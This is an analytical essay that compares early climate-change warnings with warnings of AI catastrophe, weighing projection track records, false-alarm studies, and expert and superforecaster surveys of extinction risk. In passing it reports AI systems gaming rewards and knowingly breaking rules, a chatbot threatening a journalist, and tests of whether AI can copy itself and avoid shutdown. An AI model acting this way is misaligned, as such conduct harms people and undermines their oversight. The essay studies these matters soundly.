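In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar presented data to the Royal Meteorological Society to argue that burning fuel was already raising temperatures (Physics Today's *The Discovery of Global Warming*). Most scientists found this implausible too. According to Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), researchers learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century after 1896.

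Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide continuously in 1958, and his measurements soon showed that the gas was building up in the air, but not how much warming would follow. Rahmstorf (2015) recounts that President Johnson's advisers, who warned about carbon dioxide in 1965, could not quantify the warming and said they needed better models and faster computers.

Nine scientists led by Jule Charney of MIT met for five days in 1979 and wrote the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*. By then carbon dioxide had risen from about 314 parts per million to about 334. Charney's group judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would most probably cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, the source of the long-standing range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. They looked for any physical effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. They also thought the oceans might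 absorb enough heat to hide the warming for decades, so people might get no clear sign until a large change was inevitable.

In June 1988 James Hansen of NASA testified to a US Senate committee, prominently featuring his new model projections for three possible emissions paths. He called the middle path, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible.

### How well the projections did

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low.

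A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra trapped heat:

implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the extra heat people caused the planet to trap, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the extra heat from doubling carbon dioxide. Suppose a modeller assumed a ΔF of 2 and predicted 1°C of warming, but the actual ΔF was 1 and the planet warmed by 0.5°C. The forecast was twice the actual warming, yet the formula gives 1.85°C in both cases, so the physics was right. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

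Hansen's Scenario B predicted about 54% too much warming. It assumed trapped heat would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because of methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. If warming is proportional to trapped heat, correcting for this leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made their forecasts too hot. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forecasts too cool, and the errors roughly cancelled. But these modellers forecast warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so they were not just extending a trend.

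Exxon's own scientists did about as well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes applied similar tests to 16 projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that 63 to 83% were accurate. The scientists forecast an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Their work is less independent than it looks, because they typically built their models with outside researchers. It is still strong testimony, because the company had a clear interest in the opposite answer and its public statements mostly promoted doubt. A warning from an AI company is harder to interpret, since saying that a product is dangerously capable may also help to sell it.

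### What made the warning credible before the harm

By 1979 the case for warming had strengths that did not depend on anyone seeing damage:

- **A measured mechanism.** Physicists knew how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and Keeling's measurements showed the gas accumulating.
- **A quantity to predict.** Charney's group gave a figure with a margin of error, and later observations could have proved it wrong.
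- **Independent lines of evidence.** Detailed models, simpler models and the basic physics all pointed to warming, and the measurements of the air did not depend on any model.

In 1896, Arrhenius had a mechanism for warming by carbon dioxide and an estimate of its size, but no measurements showing that the gas was building up in the atmosphere. His critics were wrong, but without those measurements their doubts were not unreasonable.

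Researchers have measured part of the mechanism behind AI warnings, having seen systems pursue rewards in unintended ways and knowingly break rules. It is harder to show that such behavior would lead to a takeover. Adding carbon dioxide strengthens an effect that physicists can measure in a laboratory, but nobody has shown that cheating on a task grows into a lasting pursuit of power as systems improve.

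Forecasts of AI capability predict something measurable. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four or five months, the trend can be tested on next year's models. Forecasts of danger lack a measurable quantity comparable to climate sensitivity. A 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe within a century is compatible with almost anything that happens this decade. A more testable warning would predict how often models of a given ability will knowingly break rules, and by when.

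The date matters because anyone who gives an early warning has to explain why the harm hasn't appeared yet. Charney's group explained that the oceans would delay warming, and Exxon's scientists gave a date by which the delay should end. Defenders of AI warnings can reasonably say that current systems are not yet capable enough to take control. But unless they also give a date or a level of ability at which that explanation would no longer hold, it can be used to defend a false warning as well as a true one.

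The AI case is weakest on independent evidence. Instrumental convergence, the comparison with chimpanzees and Carlsmith's chain of probabilities all assume that a highly capable system might act against people in pursuit of its aims. If that assumption is wrong, all three fail. Experiments on real models provide a separate kind of evidence, but companies train those models in similar ways on much the same text, so the results are not fully independent of one another. Climate modellers shared assumptions too. Charney's group, for instance, suspected that the standard treatment of the deep ocean was wrong, but they could tell that the mistake would delay the warming without preventing it. Nobody can similarly predict how a mistake in the argument for AI takeover would change its conclusion.

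Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do resemble climate science in 1979. Forecasts that people will lose control of these systems are closer to Callendar's work in 1938. He had some data that fitted his theory, but most of his colleagues didn't accept his explanation.

### AI predictions that events have tested

People who worry about AI now also have a track record of predictions. Ord reviewed part of it in his 2024 talk, and later events have tested some of the rest.

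| Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Machines will pursue the goal people give them even where it differs from what people want | Correct, first in toy systems and later in leading models |
| Developers will race one another and cut corners on safety | Largely correct |
| AI systems will learn about human values by reading what people have written | Correct |
| The danger will come from agents trained to win, like game-playing systems | Language models took the lead instead, though companies now turn them into agents |
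| AI will pass through the whole range of human ability very quickly | Partly correct in some subjects, wrong as a general description |

The prediction about flawed goals is the best of these. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. No machine of the time could have done much harm by pursuing the wrong purpose, so he was reasoning from theory, as Arrhenius was. But Wiener gave no rate or date, and any programmer already knew that computers follow instructions literally. His success supports the first step of the argument for catastrophe but offers little support for the later ones.

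Much the same is true of racing. Ord recalls that people had long expected competition to erode safety. In 2023 Microsoft, hoping to win search customers from Google, released a chatbot that threatened a journalist with revenge for a negative story. Ord calls the system badly misaligned, though he adds that it was imitating a vengeful character, not really seeking revenge. Google then merged its two AI laboratories and pushed its models into products faster. The forecast was right, but someone who understood business could have made it without having any opinion about AI.

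The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the forecast about human values, and it makes the outlook less frightening. When Ord wrote his book, the leading systems had learned to beat opponents at games such as Go. They contained no information about what people value, and it was very unclear how anyone could supply it. Language models have since been trained on about a trillion words, including fiction in which people judge one another's behaviour. Ord concludes that these systems now have plenty of information about ethics, and that the challenge is to make them care about it. Teaching machines what people want has turned out easier than he and others feared. Defenders of the older argument can answer that it never depended on machines being ignorant of human values. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a superintelligent machine might understand exactly what its makers had meant and still not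 do it.

The forecast about speed came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. He expected accelerating progress to carry AI through the human level of ability in a very short time, because he saw nothing special about that level. Ord replied that it is special for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote, and that progress might stall there unless developers found a new approach. Neither account quite fits 2026. Progress has not stalled at the top of human ability, but AI has not passed people at everything at once either, since models outdo experts at some cryptography but not ordinary employees at office work.

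People worried about AI have been better at predicting what would go wrong than which systems would cause it or in what order. None of these outcomes tests their most important prediction, that people will permanently lose control.

The way people compile such lists is also a problem. Hausfather and colleagues searched the literature for every early projection that met fixed criteria, so they counted failures as well as successes. Ord picked a few examples for a talk, and nobody can work out a success rate from those.

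### False alarms

The comparison with climate change has a worse version of the same problem, because people choose it knowing that the warning came true. Someone who wanted the opposite lesson could choose warnings of famine. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, because farmers adopted higher-yielding crops and the food supply grew faster than the population.

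Ehrlich had a plausible mechanism, a measured trend in population and a numerical forecast with a date, so he met some of the conditions that made Charney's group credible. But his number was wrong, and he misjudged how people would respond. Climate projections also did worst at predicting human behavior, since much of the error in Hansen's Scenario B came from overestimating emissions. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on how companies and governments will behave.

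A fairer test uses warnings that were not selected for being true or false. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, using a list another researcher had published in 1977. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Valid warnings came more often from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They also tended to appear on their own rather than amid other health scares. The amount of hype was unrelated to whether a warning proved valid.

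AI warnings do only moderately well by these signs, since some come from university research and others from campaigners or companies, and all amid enormous publicity. But Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT would have done badly, because she wrote as a journalist when other scares were fresh in people's minds.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that others had called false alarms. They took most of them from a few books by critics of regulation and checked each case against scientific reviews.

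| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Authorities never regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another one | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

Global warming is listed among the real risks because two books from the mid-1990s dismissed it. That is a good reason to be wary of anyone who confidently calls a warning false.

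Hansen and Tickner's figure of 4 false alarms in 88 warnings leaves out some false warnings, because they counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that there was no such risk. Large studies found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but that scare doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, making 35% of them false. That is not far from Mazur's 42%, though the two studies share some cases.

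Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They also conclude that false alarms are much rarer than real dangers people ignored, but their list contains only alleged false alarms, so it can't support that comparison. Their scheme would group AI catastrophe with the 32 undecided cases, and it might stay there for a long time, because showing that something is safe usually takes more evidence than raising an alarm.

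One of the four confirmed false alarms shows how a warning can seem better supported than it is. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. Experts feared a pandemic because major epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, deadly strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy years, and new strains had always led to epidemics before. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine, but the flu never came back, and officials stopped the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.

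Those reasons all came from the same short history of epidemics, so they were less independent than they looked. The eleven-year cycle was based on outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968. A more direct test suggested the virus was mild, since four of the six volunteers whom British researchers gave it to developed minor symptoms. Ford's advisers still had a defensible case, because a real pandemic might have killed millions. Several arguments for AI catastrophe could likewise agree because they draw on the same limited evidence.

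### How far the comparison goes

The climate case shows that the absence of harm does not prove a warning false. In 1979 the lack of obvious warming was very weak evidence against the theory, because the theory allowed for a delay. Neither the climate case nor Mazur's sample of warnings provides a probability for AI risk. Over half of the warnings in that sample were valid, but they concerned damage to some people's health, which is far more common than extinction.

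The climate scientists' success was also limited to temperature. Charney's group said they could not yet predict regional changes well enough to judge the consequences for society. An equivalent success for AI would be correctly forecasting what systems can do, which would not settle whether people would lose control of them.

Callendar's colleagues could have responded sensibly without believing him, by starting careful measurements of carbon dioxide in 1938, twenty years before Keeling did. This would have cost a tiny fraction of what it would cost to change the world's energy supply, and if Callendar had been wrong, the measurements would have shown it. The closest equivalent for AI is to measure whether systems break rules more or less often as they become more capable, and whether corrections made in training last. Those results would help settle the question either way, and researchers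 can collect them before anyone agrees on the size of the danger.

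## Which experts to defer to, and on what question

Most people can't check a climate model or an AI experiment, so they have to trust someone who can. The obvious rule is to trust climate scientists about climate risk and AI researchers about AI risk. Becker relies on something like this rule when he says that Ord and MacAskill disagree with mainstream climate science.

Deferring equally to experts in both fields doesn't show which risk is greater. Climate scientists study how the air, oceans and ice respond to greenhouse gases, and AI researchers build and test software. Neither field trains people to judge whether the last few thousand humans would survive a disaster. The two fields have also answered different questions. AI researchers have repeatedly estimated the probability of extinction, but nobody seems to have surveyed climate scientists for an estimate.

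### What AI researchers have said

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The question set no deadline, so respondents could include catastrophes centuries away. AI Impacts also asked three similarly worded questions. The median was 10% on one of the four and 5% on the others, according to the group's *FAQ*.

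Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. If many sceptics stayed away for that reason, the median is too high. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but the share of all invited researchers who would do so could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

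The answers about timing also suggest that many respondents gave quick impressions. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend.

AI researchers seemed much less worried when a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 of them in summer 2024. Of these, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). When asked what worried them most, only 3% prioritized existential risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not".

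That doesn't follow from the 3%, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that AI more capable than people would probably turn out well, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The London team itself valued the answers as evidence of what researchers worry about, not as predictions.

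*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is an opinion about policy, which a researcher might hold out of concern about cyberattacks or lost jobs, so it can't be turned into a probability of extinction.

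### Asking the language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question five times each. The median answer was 10%, the same as Ord's figure, and the middle 90% ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

This looks like an impressive consensus, but Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments. Developers train these models on much the same text, which probably includes published polls of experts, and then adjust how they respond. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as

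n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the 241 models count as two. Even those two would mostly repeat human opinions that a reader could look up directly.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as copying. The higher estimates might reflect information about the models' own abilities, or more capable models might just reproduce the writing of worried experts more faithfully. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates persist when developers keep published estimates out of the training data.

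### The missing survey of climate scientists

Two surveys of IPCC authors covered warming and its effects, but not extinction. The Guardian contacted 843 senior IPCC report authors, and 77% of the 383 who replied expected at least 2.5°C of warming by 2100, according to Common Dreams. In a smaller survey by Nature, 92 of 233 IPCC authors replied, and most of them expected "catastrophic" effects within their lifetimes (Gizmodo).

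In a Yale poll reported by The Independent, 39% of Americans thought climate change had a better than even chance of wiping out humanity. Every specialist in this dispute who has estimated that chance puts it far lower.

Without a survey, both sides of the argument over Becker's claim are guessing. His critics fairly object that he relies on experts whom Torres selected. But their own view, that most climate scientists don't expect extinction even from extreme warming, is also an impression, though a plausible one. Both sides could be right, because Becker's claim is about civilisation and his critics' view is about human survival.

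In the discussion of Becker's book, a commenter who had talked to people at the IPCC suggested another double standard. The commenter doubted that climate experts think existential risk from warming is much less likely than AI experts think it is from AI. The commenter could be right on Bostrom's wide definition of existential risk, which the comment used, since a climate scientist who expects a lasting economic decline might give a high probability. A fair test would ask IPCC authors the AI Impacts question with "climate change" in place of "AI". If their median were 1%, AI would still rank higher, but by a factor of 5 rather than 100.

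### Silence and caution

The IPCC's silence about extinction is weak evidence for a low estimate, though defenders of the low climate figures sometimes treat it as if it were one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the IPCC would have had a 20% chance of staying silent if the risk were 1 in 10, 90% if it were 1 in 1,000, and 95% if it were 1 in a million. Its silence would then count heavily against 1 in 10 but would barely help distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, the figures people actually argue about.

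The IPCC also has little research to assess on how warming could cause extinction or global catastrophe. According to *Climate Endgame*, the closest attempts to study this are popular science books. Kemp and his co-authors blame the gap partly on scientists' reluctance to sound alarmist, which they think the IPCC's need for consensus can make worse. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* (Peñuelas and Nogué, 2023) makes much the same argument, but in such similar words that it adds little independent support.

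If scientists' caution had lowered their estimates, past temperature projections should mostly have been too low, but Hausfather and colleagues found that they weren't. Caution seems to affect which subjects scientists study more than what they find, so multiplying the climate estimate by some factor can't correct for it.

Climate scientists may also be the wrong people to ask about the later steps. In the 1990s Nordhaus surveyed 19 people about economic damage from warming. The three natural scientists in one group expected about 30 times as much damage as the economists who worked outside environmental economics, according to *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021). The scientists knew more about the climate and the economists more about economies, so deferring to experts could support either estimate. Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*,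 points to another group, researchers who study disasters and industrial accidents. They were working on rare, extreme events before 1988, and he thinks *Climate Endgame* should have drawn on that work.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

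Specialists were more worried than superforecasters about nuclear war as well as AI. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for extinction through nuclear war as 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. The specialists' figure is about seven times higher for nuclear war and eight times higher for AI. Specialists may know something that generalists don't, or they may come to overrate a danger after spending their careers on it. Either way, it is unfair to compare a specialist's estimate for one danger with a generalist's for another. If climate specialists' estimate were also eight times Ord's, it would be 0.8%, which is still below the AI experts' 3%.

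The tournament's published extinction forecasts have no entry for man-made climate change, although the organisers did ask about climate, including warming and the cost of clean technology. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, and their medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases add up to less than half of that. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the overall median, and nobody can tell how much of the remainder reflects worries about warming, so the tournament can't be used to rank AI risk against climate risk.

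The form of the question may matter even more than who answers it. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but the tournament hadn't tested this. Even an effect a thousandth as strong would matter as much as the whole gap between Ord's estimates for AI and climate.

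### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics included nine superforecasters. The organisers found the eleven worried participants, all specialists, through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The participants read, debated and held video calls for eight weeks.

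The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even some of that movement was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because attention from policymakers and the public had increased after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disbelief in advanced AI doesn't explain it either, since both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances,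 40% for the worried and 30% for the sceptics, of AI doing humanity severe harm, including outcomes well short of extinction.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report, by 2030, that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning the answer to that would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Asking the same people again after the incidents of 2026 would be worthwhile.

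### Who was right about 2025

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to what happened on four measures of AI progress, on average | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
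| Probability of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. A general tendency to expect fast technological progress would explain both results, so the experts' better record on AI may not be a reason to trust their view of its danger.

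Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public but did not beat a simple formula that extended past trends. The accuracy of their forecasts for 2025 also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risk up to 2100.

The result still gives some reason to think the superforecasters' 0.38% may be too low, because they underestimated the speed of AI progress, which affects the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*), the median expert put the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. If learning that progress was fast raised the superforecasters' extinction figure by the same factor of five, it would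 reach 1.9%. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the superforecasters originally expected slow progress and that they agree with the experts about how speed affects the risk.

### Selection and incentives

How worried a group is depends a great deal on how its members came to be in it. Before the discussion at a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap between that answer and the researchers' 5% to self-selection.

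| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| 59 people at a 2026 summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

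The outcomes differ, but not by enough to explain a range this wide. Selection also affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%, and those who finished may have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

People who think AI is extremely dangerous may avoid building it, which would make AI researchers as a whole too relaxed about the risk. Climate science probably attracts people who already care about the environment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried tended to know least about such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade those who read them, or perhaps only people who are already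 worried read them.

Many employees of AI companies have not been reassuring about AI risk, even though they have a financial incentive to be. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Such a slowdown could hurt their own employers, which makes the request more credible than an advertisement. But it would also restrain their rivals, and the statement gives no probability of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that several heads of AI companies have mentioned chances of roughly 10 to 25% in interviews and carried on building. They may not believe the numbers, or they may think that someone less careful would build the same systems if they stopped.

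### What deference can settle

Experts earn trust by checking their predictions against outcomes. Climate scientists have done this with global temperature for about fifty years, so a layperson has good reason to accept the IPCC's range for how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. AI researchers get results within months, but the tournament suggests that extending a measured trend works at least as well as asking them. Disaster researchers have more relevant experience than either group with how societies cope with extreme events, but no experts have been able to check their predictions about human extinction.

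Ranking the two dangers by deference requires the same people to judge both, and two sources come close to that. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That leaves about 2 points for everything else, so climate change can't rank above AI. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert attributed to AI about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity if AI progress is rapid, which also ranks AI first. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to about 30%, and climate change would need to account for 43% of the remaining risk to tie with it.

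These answers modestly support ranking AI risk above climate risk, but they don't support a ratio of 100 to 1, because neither group gave a separate figure for climate. The respondents also read many of the same books and articles as Ord's readers.

Averaging rival experts' estimates doesn't produce a reliable number either. After those eight weeks, the two groups' final figures were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, which happens to match Ord's estimate, but their geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. Forecasters use both methods, so a reader who wants to defer has to choose between them, and choosing well requires some view about which group is more likely to be wrong.
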